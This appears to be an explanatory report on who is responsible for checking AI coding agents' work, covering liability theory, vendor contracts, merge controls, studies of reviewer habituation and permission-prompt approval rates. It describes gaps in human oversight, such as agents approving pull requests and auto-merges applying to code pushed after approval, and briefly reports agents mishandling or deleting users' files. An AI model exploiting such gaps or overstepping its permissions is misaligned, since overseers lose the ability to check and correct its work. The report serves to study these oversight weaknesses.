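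Romanchuk and Bondar's model also measures whether reviewers understand changes, not how much harm the changes do. Suppose better tests reduce faulty changes from one in fifty to one in two hundred. At 48 changes a day, faults would fall from roughly one a day to one every four days, even if the reviewer read nothing. Customers would be better off, although the responsibility vacuum would be just as large. Romanchuk and Bondar say an organisation must choose between producing less, making people answerable for batches or systems rather than single changes, and openly letting the system decide while the organisation bears the liability. They do not recommend less automation.

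### Why a company might accept unchecked work

A manager has the authority to send 48 changes a day to one reviewer and can calculate how much time that leaves for each, though perhaps nobody understands the decision to merge a particular change.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation of why a company might deploy work it has not verified. In the model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Deploying unverified work then becomes rational, because the company keeps the gains and other people bear part of the risk. The paper also predicts that the supply of capable reviewers will shrink if agents take over the routine work on which junior staff learn. These are theoretical predictions, not observations. If the paper is right about the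 incentive, asking companies to be more careful will have little effect unless they bear the cost of failure. Liability is one of the remedies it proposes.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted to replace much of the inquiry into fault with simpler rules of strict liability. He aimed to minimise three kinds of cost together: the harm and the precautions against it, the burden of bearing a loss that could be spread more widely, and running the legal system.

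*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares liability rules by the incentives they create. In the basic version, a party spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h.

Suppose the shop is preparing a new release of its payment system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing customers a $1 million loss. A second reviewer who specialises in payments would charge $4,000 and cut the chance to 0.4 per cent. Hiring her would reduce the expected loss from $10,000 to $4,000. Even with her fee, the total would be $8,000, so the shop should hire her.

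If the employer is liable for the whole loss, it has a reason to hire the second reviewer. If only the first reviewer is liable, that incentive almost disappears. She cannot hire a colleague with the shop's money, reduce her own queue, or pay $1 million. If everything she owns is worth $50,000, her expected loss is $500 without a second reviewer and $200 with one. Hiring a second reviewer would therefore reduce her expected loss by only $300, although it would save customers $6,000.

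Shavell analyses this weakness in *The judgment proof problem* (1986), named after the lawyers' term for people too poor to pay what a court orders. Insurance may not solve it. If the reviewer bought cover for the full $1 million, 95 per cent of the premium would pay for losses she could never have paid herself, so she might reasonably decline. An employer can usually pay more, and can spread the loss through insurance or prices. The approval record makes the reviewer easy to identify, which saves legal costs, but she could have done little to prevent the harm.

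Polinsky and Shavell point out that liability placed on employees can still reach the employer indirectly, because employees who face penalties demand higher pay. In this example, the extra pay is too small to change the employer's decision. A reviewer who weighs only her expected loss will want about $500 more to approve the release, so the employer has no reason to spend $4,000 on a specialist instead.

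Besides care, Shavell considers activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity a party undertakes, such as how many changes a company has its agents write. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care does not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the release is worth $6,000 to the shop. Under negligence, the shop would hire the specialist for $4,000 and go ahead, gaining $2,000 while customers bear an expected loss of $4,000. Under strict liability, the release would cost $8,000, so the shop would cancel it. This is a reason to make the employer strictly liable, but only for dangerous work. In a later paper, Shavell notes that strict liability can do little to reduce risk when an activity is safe if done carefully. Courts could narrow the difference between the two rules by treating a manageable review load as part of proper care.

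The cheapest cost avoider may be the company that sells the agent rather than the employer, since that company might be able to teach the agent once, for all its customers, to label repeated payment requests. Precautions can also depend on one another. For example, a specialist whom the shop hires still has to read the change. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) revisit Calabresi's idea in *Sharing Residual Liability* and note that the law has traditionally put all residual liability, which covers the loss that remains, on one side or the other.

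Employer liability can also backfire. An employer's liability for an employee's wrongs is a common form of vicarious liability (Sykes 1988, *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*). *Beyond Master-Servant* objects that vicarious liability does not usually extend to independent contractors, so it encourages organisations to give up direct control and hire contractors who cannot pay damages. The shop might send its pull requests to a freelance reviewer who has few assets and knows its systems less well.

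### A reviewer who refuses to sign

A good argument for reviewer liability is that a reviewer who cannot buy a specialist's time can still withhold her approval, and having to pay for a failure gives her a strong reason to do so. If enough reviewers refuse, the company must slow its agents down or pay for more checking. Some evidence suggests that people would respond this way. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and relied less on automation. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 43.9 per cent of respondents said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4 per cent for one written by a person. These are stated intentions, given without the pressure of a manager waiting for the release.

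However, a reviewer may refuse work that is well worth its risk, because she would bear part of the loss from a bad release and gain little from a good one. If the release were worth $20,000 to the shop, going ahead with the specialist would be sensible at a total cost of $8,000, but a reviewer who could lose her savings might still refuse. Her employer could then look for a colleague who is more desperate or less aware of the danger, so refusal is most effective where reviewers are hard to replace.

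Polinsky and Shavell allow for liability on both parties. They argue that penalizing individuals can lead to useful extra care when the state can punish an employee more heavily than a firm can, and that the firm should then be liable for the harm minus whatever the employee pays. For the $1 million loss, a reviewer might owe $50,000 and the employer $950,000. The employer would still save $5,700 in expected payments by hiring the specialist for $4,000, so it would have a financial reason to listen if the reviewer refused to sign without one.

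## What vendor contracts and code platforms say about who must check

An employer that has to refund customers for an agent's mistake may try to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent, but the contract will probably not help much. Companies that sell AI coding tools tend to give customers the rights to the generated code and leave them responsible for whether it works. The platforms where teams merge the code have separate rules about who must approve it, and nobody seems to have written those rules and the vendor contracts with each other in mind.

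### What customers agree to

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares fourteen policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Most of them give users rights to the output but leave them with the risk of errors. OpenAI assigns users whatever rights it has in the output but requires them to evaluate it for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". Anthropic also assigns its rights, but customers use the service at their own risk. Replit, a coding platform, warns that AI-generated code may be wrong or incomplete and accepts no liability for its accuracy. OpenAI does protect enterprise customers against some claims about output, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

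Treude objects that these contracts treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of a tool. That makes sense when a developer reads a suggested line of code and accepts it, but less so when an agent plans and carries out a large change with little supervision. Treude also notes that vendors rarely mention these obligations in the product itself. At the shop, if an administrator created the account, the reviewer may never have seen them.

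The *Terms of Service* for Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, illustrate the risks the shop could take on under this bargain. Clause 1.4 makes the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions" (the code and other output the user receives). Treude focuses mainly on a different Cursor clause, under which users compensate Anysphere for certain claims, but clause 1.4 deals with checking much more directly. According to Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, Cursor added its warning about the limits of suggestions, and the rule that users bear the risks, in June 2025. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that the clause was still there in the version dated 3 September 2026.

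The terms also cap what Anysphere can owe a user, as far as the law allows, at $100 or the fees paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. If the shop had paid $3,000 in that period and lost $1 million on a bad release, it could recover at most $3,000 from Anysphere. The cap does not bind the shop's customers, who never agreed to it. A company that has negotiated a master services agreement with Anysphere is covered by that agreement instead, which may have better terms.

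Courts might not enforce all of these terms. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They found that the terms make users solely responsible for outputs, although users have no control over how the model works, and they argue that this may be unfair under EU consumer law. Their argument is not a court ruling, and a business that buys a coding agent generally cannot rely on consumer protection. Statutory duties can also apply regardless of the contract.

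These contracts divide responsibility between a vendor and its customer, which is usually an organisation. Clause 1.4 therefore does not oblige the shop's reviewer personally to check anything. She must answer for the payment change only if her employer has decided so. A freelancer who signs up in her own name, however, takes on the duty herself.

### Comparing the contracts with the platforms

Treude proposed tying responsibility to particular events in a team's work, so that people would not have to reconstruct it after a failure. Farrag and Saber took up this idea in a preprint, revised in September 2026 and not yet peer reviewed. In August they archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents. The collection covers four tools: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. It also includes GitHub's merge controls and eighteen policy documents from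 seven companies.

Farrag and Saber divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, planning, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. For each event they looked for five things, which they call dimensions:

- authority, or who may act;
- execution, or who acted and under what recorded identity;
- verification, or who must check and whether anything forces them to;
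- consequence, or whom the contract makes responsible for the output;
- record, or what trace remains afterwards.

Farrag and Saber found almost nothing about the nine events in the eighteen policy documents they searched. Words naming five of the events had no matches. Words naming the other four had seventy matches in total, none of them about software work. "Assignment", for example, meant the transfer of a licence or of the agreement itself. A customer can therefore have a duty to check the output without the contract specifying when, or by what act, someone should do it.

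The duty also varies in ways that are hard to explain. GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate output before using it, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents GitHub provides for volume-licence customers, who are likely to run far more agents. Those documents refer to Microsoft terms that Farrag and Saber did not collect, so the duty may be there. Their entry for Devin has a similar weakness because it relies on the terms for Cognition's website. They did not collect Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which makes customers responsible for all uses of the service through their access. That responsibility is broad, but it is not in itself a duty to check output.

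To test their classification of the checking mechanisms, Farrag and Saber had a second person repeat it without seeing the first coder's answers. He agreed on twelve of thirteen decisions about whether a mechanism compels a check, and on eleven of twelve about whether a person performs it. They report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that coders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

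Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. On the first question pₒ is 0.92 and pₑ is about 0.60, so kappa is 0.81. On the second question kappa is 0.75. These are good scores, but they come from very few decisions, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend down to 0.44 and 0.28 respectively. Both disagreements were about GitHub's rule that Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The second coder could not find the rule in the archive because the page had failed to download. The authors then retrieved it.

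Claims that something was missing from the documentation did much worse. Readers who had not made the claims refuted five of the study's eight. For example, the first coder found nothing in Claude Code's documentation that would hold back a merge, but Saber, who later read the full set of pages with help from an AI assistant, found a page describing such a block. One of the remaining three claims needed a substantial qualification. The study's main finding is also a claim that something is missing, which is a reason for caution about it.

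### Cursor's evaluating agent

Farrag and Saber's main case concerns a product that does the very thing clause 1.4 makes the user responsible for. The agent in Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* assigns reviewers to pull requests and, if the customer turns on the option, approves those it considers low-risk. On the shop's payment change it would work roughly like this:

1. An event the team has chosen, such as the opening of the pull request, starts the agent.
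2. The agent looks in the repository for policy files, in which the team can set out its rules for approval.
3. If the team has turned on risk scoring, the agent rates the risk of the change.
4. If the team has also chosen to use findings from Cursor's bug-finding and security agents, the approving agent waits up to about eight minutes for any checks they have started.
5. It approves the change if the change meets the team's criteria and falls within the maximum risk the team allows. Otherwise it withholds approval, and it may ask a person to review.

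Cursor warns that this "does not replace a full code review". But Farrag and Saber read 26 distinct pages of Cursor's documentation and found no general requirement for a person to approve an agent's work before a merge. They found two narrower safeguards: the agent will not approve a change if Cursor's other reviewing agents report a problem that needs a person, and a change that rewrites the approval policy cannot be approved on the basis of the new wording.

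Whether the agent would have approved the payment change depends largely on what someone at the shop had written beforehand. A policy file in the payments folder requiring human review should have prevented approval. Without one, the agent would have had to detect the danger from a diff in which every line did what it appeared to do. By default, a finished run also reports a successful status check even when the agent has declined to approve, which could mislead a colleague in a hurry.

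Farrag and Saber do not think Cursor contradicts itself. On an ordinary reading of the contract, a customer responsible for evaluating code can delegate the work and remain responsible, much as a landlord who must keep the wiring safe can hire an electrician. This arrangement could be sensible, since the shop knows its payment system better than Anysphere does, but it puts the cost on the wrong party wherever Anysphere is the cheapest cost avoider. Clause 1.7 makes users solely responsible when they let Cursor run code without confirmation, but approving a pull request is not running code, and no clause mentions approval by an agent.

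Farrag and Saber object that an approval looks the same whether a person or Cursor's agent made the judgement, so it can't show whether the customer evaluated anything. This is slightly overstated, because GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent. But Cursor's automations run under the account of whoever configured them until the team moves them to a shared account, and Farrag and Saber found no page confirming that GitHub would mark the automations' actions as an agent's.

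### Whether anything compels a check, and who performs it

Frameworks for governing AI often place human oversight on a single scale, from a person in the loop to a person out of it. Farrag and Saber first used a similar scale but dropped it because Cursor's product did not fit. The product blocks a change until it has been checked, which suggests strong oversight, but no person does the checking. They therefore ask separately whether a product blocks unchecked changes and whether a person does the checking. The table applies both questions to the rules they found for merging.

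| Tool | Rule | Does it hold back the merge? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | Yes | A person |
| Claude Code, in auto mode | A second AI model blocks the merge of a pull request that no person has approved | Yes, unless a person manually allows it | A person |
| Claude Code, outside auto mode | Anthropic advises users to review changes before merging | No | A person, if anyone |
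| Devin | Cognition recommends human review but also offers automatic merging | No | A person, if anyone |
| Cursor's approval product | An agent may approve changes up to a chosen level of risk | Yes, if the repository requires approvals | An agent |

Even when the rules require a person to act, they require very little. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor and does not run automated workflows on its pull requests until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises reading the code first, but the button works whether or not the person has done so. The requirement is for security, since the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub gave administrators a way to turn it off because waiting for the click delays the test results (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

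Even before coding agents, teams approved some code changes without anyone reading them. For years, they have used bots that automatically merge routine updates if they meet fixed rules, such as being minor and passing the tests. Teams have also long blocked changes that fail required tests. Farrag and Saber consider it new for software to both assess the content of a particular change and issue the approval itself.

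Of the four vendors, only Cursor described this in its documentation when the material was collected. Sixteen days later, GitHub announced the setting that lets Copilot submit approvals that count. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, so the shop could exclude the payments folder, and GitHub cancels the approval if anyone pushes new code. The announcement leaves open whether Copilot may approve a pull request that Copilot's own coding agent wrote. Smaller companies sell similar products. Greptile approves a change only if its own review gives the top score and the risk is low enough. A finding by cubic stops blocking approval when someone replies that it is wrong, and the pull request's author and bots such as coding agents are among those allowed to do this.

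Teams can usually avoid the compulsory checks as well. Farrag and Saber list fifteen mechanisms that compel a check, and customers can switch thirteen of them on or off, or may be able to bypass them. Farrag and Saber inferred the default for nine of the fifteen because no vendor stated it for every tool concerned. Claude Code starts in auto mode on several plans, but not in headless runs, where no person is at the terminal to notice a bad merge.

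An approval can also apply to code the reviewer never saw. GitHub lets a team set a pull request to merge automatically once it has the required approvals and its tests pass. If an agent with write access then pushes another edit, the automatic merge stays on. Two optional settings would prevent this, one that cancels old approvals when the code changes and one that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push. Farrag and Saber infer that both are off by default. A reviewer could approve a safe version of the payment change and later be listed as the approver of a different version.

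### What the record leaves out

Farrag and Saber checked thirty-six combinations of four tools and nine events, and found none where the vendor described a record that the customer had checked the output. The records show that someone submitted a review or merged a change, but not that anyone carried out the check the contract requires. Many of their other claims about absence failed, so another reader might still find a counterexample, although Saber did not find one when separately reading the vendors' pages.

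GitHub's audit log comes closest. It records that a person submitted a review, but it lists no field for whether the review was an approval or only a comment, or for what the reviewer assessed. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record cannot show who endorsed the change and why. They overstate the first point, because the pull request page normally still shows who approved the change. Their point about the reasons is stronger, because neither the log nor an approval without comments gives them. Unless the repository requires approvals, GitHub also lets a developer merge a change without submitting a review, so there may be no sign that she read it, even if she did so carefully.

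Farrag and Saber acknowledge that the platforms could argue in their defence that reading leaves no natural trace and that a compulsory statement would prove only that someone had filled it in. A box labelled "I have checked this change" would become another thing to click. A written answer to a question about the change would be harder to fake, although a reviewer could ask an agent to write it.

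None of this shows how often reviewers skip the check, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can leave identical records. Farrag and Saber identify something an investigator would lack, but they found no dispute that depended on a missing record, and they do not show whether the gap has harmed anyone yet.

### The Linux kernel's rule for submitters

Open-source projects often have no vendor contract to rely on when they accept code from strangers, so some have written their own rules. For the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits AI-written code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

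The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* say that contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, and should not submit it otherwise. If they do, the maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel, may reject the submission without a detailed review. The guidelines' reason is that tools can increase the number of contributions while reviewers' time remains scarce.

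At the shop, a rule like this would have made the requester responsible for understanding the payment change before asking a colleague to read it. The reviewer could have asked what happens if the payment company charges a card but does not reply in time. A vague answer would have given her a good reason to reject the change, even if she knew little about payments. The rule would be harder to follow in a company, where a requester may not feel free to hold back a fix that their manager wants by Friday.

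The kernel's sign-off stays in the code's permanent history, so it lasts much longer than an entry in GitHub's log. But it is still the submitter's own statement, which they can make without having read the code. Enforcement is also uncertain. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the policy followed a promise to put something in writing, without a commitment to enforce it.

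Practice has quickly departed from the Linux kernel's written rule on labelling AI-assisted code. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming particular models gave their makers free advertising. In the discussion that followed, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before accepting changes. One version of the kernel document requires the shorter label, but the copy on the kernel's documentation site has no labelling rule. The separate guidelines ask contributors to disclose their use of AI tools, but a missing label in the kernel's history is not evidence that a person wrote the code.

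## Records and surveys of how agent code is reviewed

It is hard to tell from one approval whether the reviewer read the change carefully. With thousands of approvals, researchers can at least see whether people comment less, approve more or take longer as agents write more of the code. Two studies from 2026 use such records, one from inside a company and the other from public GitHub projects. Several surveys also ask developers how they review agents' work, and the developers' answers only partly match the records.

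### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

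Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes, up from almost none at the start. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

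The company coped mainly by having software review more of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reviewed with a human-written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share approved silently, meaning that the reviewer approved without writing anything, stayed at about half.

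Because the total grew so much, these percentages hide what happened to the number of reviews. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. Applying the shares to those totals gives a rough picture:

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it silently | 50 | 146 |
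| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a reviewer studying as many changes as she can and approving the rest than like the sudden collapse that Romanchuk and Bondar predict once work exceeds review capacity. But comments are a poor measure of understanding, so the records are not enough to determine which happened.

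Silent approvals were already the most common kind of review at this company before agents wrote most of the code. If the shop with the double payments worked the same way, managers who blamed the reviewer for approving without comment would be blaming her for normal practice. Even when nobody else reviewed a change, the developer who opened the pull request may have read the agent's code first.

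Reviewers read agents' code no less closely than their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-labelled changes were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more human comments. They also took about 20 per cent longer to be merged or closed after the first human review, but did not go through more rounds of revision.

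Changes that received a commented review also moved slowly. Before volume rose, one in ten took longer than about 63 hours from the first edit to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays eased because fewer changes went through commented review.

### Whether quality fell

He and colleagues found no sign that thinner review had let many more faults through. Such faults should have led developers to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Reversals per developer increased by about 1.4 times in the study's model, while pull requests as a whole increased by about 1.8 times.

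They also found that in the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after another change was merged, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Developers who used AI were busier in general, and there was no clear sign that they spent a larger share of their effort on fixes.

The merge rate was also fairly stable, drifting from 91 to 85 per cent, though He and colleagues call it essentially flat. AI-labelled changes were about as likely to be merged as others, and developers' merge rates did not noticeably change when they began using AI.

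Together, these results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught faults that people used to catch. The comments people stopped making may also never have identified many faults, since only a modest share of comments in the older Microsoft study concerned defects.

However, all three measures can miss serious harm. A high merge rate is reassuring only if reviewers still reject bad changes, because the rate would also be high if they approved everything. The fall to 85 per cent is just as hard to interpret, because reviewers may have rejected more changes or developers may have abandoned more. The share of reversals shrinks when harmless changes multiply, even if serious faults increase. Developers also often repair a fault with new code instead of undoing the old change, and those repairs are not counted as reversals.

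These measures could easily miss a fault like the double payments, which began three weeks after the merge. The search for repairs covered only the first seven or fourteen days and counted only fixes by the same author. If a payments specialist had repaired the code in the fourth week, the merge rate, the reversal count and the search for repairs would all have missed the problem. He and his colleagues had no records from the company's issue tracker, and they accept that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

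The company's own target was even less useful for spotting trouble because it counted merged changes. A silent approval counted as much as a careful one, and a refusal didn't count at all. He and colleagues found that developers had not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. They did not test whether the target put pressure on reviewers to approve changes.

This is also a single company with generous budgets and many new repositories. He et al. treat its productivity gains as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. Its review figures may be unusual too, since a company with fewer agents would have less reason to automate review.

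### Reviewers who approve more with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed individual reviewers to see whether they became less demanding as they got used to agents. The data came from about seven months of reviews of agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The sample was the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and they submitted 11,429 reviews in total.

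Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the early period to 36.8 per cent in the late one. Of the reviewers, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change.

The shift was larger between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and requests for changes fell by half, from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments attached to particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Even at the end, most reviews were not approvals, so these people were a long way from approving everything. (On GitHub, a reviewer can also comment without either approving or asking for changes.)

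To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7 per cent of the time and human-written code 37.8 per cent of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher. General leniency would have raised both rates, so it does not explain the increase for agents' code.

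This comparison has weaknesses. It uses monthly totals for all reviewers instead of following the same people over time, because only 26 had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods. The human-written changes may also have become harder on average, if developers were handing the easy tasks to agents.

More importantly, the comparison cannot rule out that the agents improved. Yu and colleagues, who had no direct measure of code quality, note that vendors updated all four main agents during 2025. Approvals rose for agents' code but not for human code, as they would if the agents had improved.

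Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely, meaning that reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences. They base this mainly on how reviewers' comments changed. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more of its work but still inspect it just as closely. They also found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be the ones whose comments fell most.

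The number of comments a reviewer writes depends on both how many faults the code has and how carefully the reviewer looks. If an agent's code improves, even a careful reviewer will approve more of it and write fewer comments.

Their evidence about timing is stronger. For most reviewers, approval rose with the number of agents' changes they had already reviewed, while the calendar date made little difference. If better agents were the cause, approval should have risen among new and experienced reviewers alike, so this favours experience as the explanation. But a reviewer's experience and the date increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Experience can also improve the code itself, if reviewers also assign the agent's tasks and learn which ones it handles well.

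The result depends heavily on GitHub Copilot. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among the 241 people who repeatedly reviewed its code changes. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the approval rate changed less, and the differences could have been due to chance.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The increase suggests a growing backlog. A reviewer with a long queue may not have had time to look at the code, and would then deserve less blame than one who could have looked but had stopped out of habit.

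Other records are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, an analysis of 278,790 review conversations. Human reviewers in that analysis went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code, a sign of more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. When people do take part, they often direct the agent instead of judging its code independently.

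### Permission prompts

Many agents prompt users for approval long before opening a pull request. For example, Claude Code used to require approval by default before running commands or editing files. Each prompt covers a single step, so a user may face hundreds in one session.

Claude Code users approve almost all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 per cent. Anthropic did not present the two figures as a trend, and they may cover different users or commands.

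An approval rate depends mostly on what the agent asks to do, so a rate of 97 per cent is not by itself evidence of careless review. Suppose that out of 1,000 commands, 30 are unhelpful and one is dangerous. A user who rejects only the 30 unhelpful commands approves 97 per cent, while a user who also rejects the dangerous one approves 96.9 per cent. The rates are nearly the same, although only the second user prevents the harm.

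Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than safety objections, but they show that users do push back on some kinds of request. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas to judge a command they have to work out what it will do.

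Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the approval prompts. It published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look ineffective. It also ran an experiment with planted dangerous commands, which tests vigilance much better than the approval rate does.

Users can approve steps automatically without paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, which found that experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of routinely approving each step. However, an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

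*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The rest described attacks shown to work or flaws with no demonstrated damage. Zhong and colleagues judged that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports.

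In 80 of those reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often by turning on what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the permission prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems. One prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, a common way of installing software. Anyone who approved it also authorised the code in that file, which the prompt did not show.

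The two groups should be blamed differently. A person who turns on YOLO mode makes one deliberate decision and usually knows it is risky, while a person who approves an opaque command may believe she has checked it. Zhong and colleagues also found causes outside the user's review more often than in it. The AI model contributed to 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands to 218.

These reports are useful for showing how approval fails. They cannot show how often agents cause harm or how often careful users prevent it, because people post about losing files but not about reading a prompt and clicking "no".

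### What developers report

Several developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues wrote that they expected AI tools to handle routine problems first, and people to remain responsible for judging whether the code was correct and suitable. Some gave legal reasons, including the risk of lawsuits against the company that develops the code.

One respondent predicted that people would have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. Another doubted that AI could safely both write and review code, because it might miss its own mistakes. Dorner and colleagues did not count how many respondents held each view. Several of the authors work at the companies they surveyed. The survey ran from December 2024 to November 2025, so some respondents answered before coding agents were in wide use.

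*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people with code review experience about AI-written pull requests they had seen. Most (77.8 per cent) had noticed more changes needing review since such pull requests became common. The survey calls the extra work "reviewability debt". A contributor may submit generated code without explaining its purpose, testing it properly or saying who will maintain it, and the reviewer then has to do that work or send the change back.

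Many respondents said they now demanded more before starting a review. About two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass, and 41.8 per cent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Nearly 65 per cent were more likely to postpone or skip reviewing a change if it had a vague, generic AI-written description.

Of the 200 respondents who gave a substantive answer about how their habits had changed, 62.5 per cent described more active checking, such as running the code themselves or examining its tests. Respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when the tests passed. For a change meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52.3 per cent would probably accept a human-written version but only 19.7 per cent an AI-written one. The question about the human version always came first, which may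 have exaggerated the difference.

In a survey by TestMu AI, a company that sells software-testing tools, 81 per cent of teams admitted merging AI-written code that they did not fully understand, according to TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*. In the same survey, 55 per cent reviewed AI-written code manually and 41 per cent ran automated checks on it before merging.

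TestMu AI has an obvious interest in these results, and its chief executive used them to argue for independent checking of AI output. TechRadar does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question, so a team that once merged code it did not fully understand may count the same as a team that does so every day. Developers also merged such code before AI, and the article gives no earlier figure for comparison.

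### Comparing the answers with the records

Both the surveys and the records show that reviewers' workload increased. Most respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reported more changes arriving, and each reviewer's load doubled at the company He and colleagues studied. The findings on how carefully people read seem to conflict, since many respondents described deeper checks while written comments became less common in both sets of records.

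Part of the explanation may be that careful checking often leaves no record. A reviewer may run a change on her own computer for half an hour, find no fault, and approve it without comment. Reviewers may also have stopped writing comments that an agent can't learn from. One respondent had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, and another now preferred a single checklist to many separate remarks. The number of comments would then fall even if reviewers checked the code just as carefully.

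Both accounts could also be true of the same person. The median reviewer at the company commented on about three changes a month. If she examined those three more closely than before, she could honestly report deeper checking while approving twice as many others without comment. The higher comment count on AI-labelled changes fits this. Surveys also ask people about the reviews they do, so they don't cover the changes that went unreviewed.

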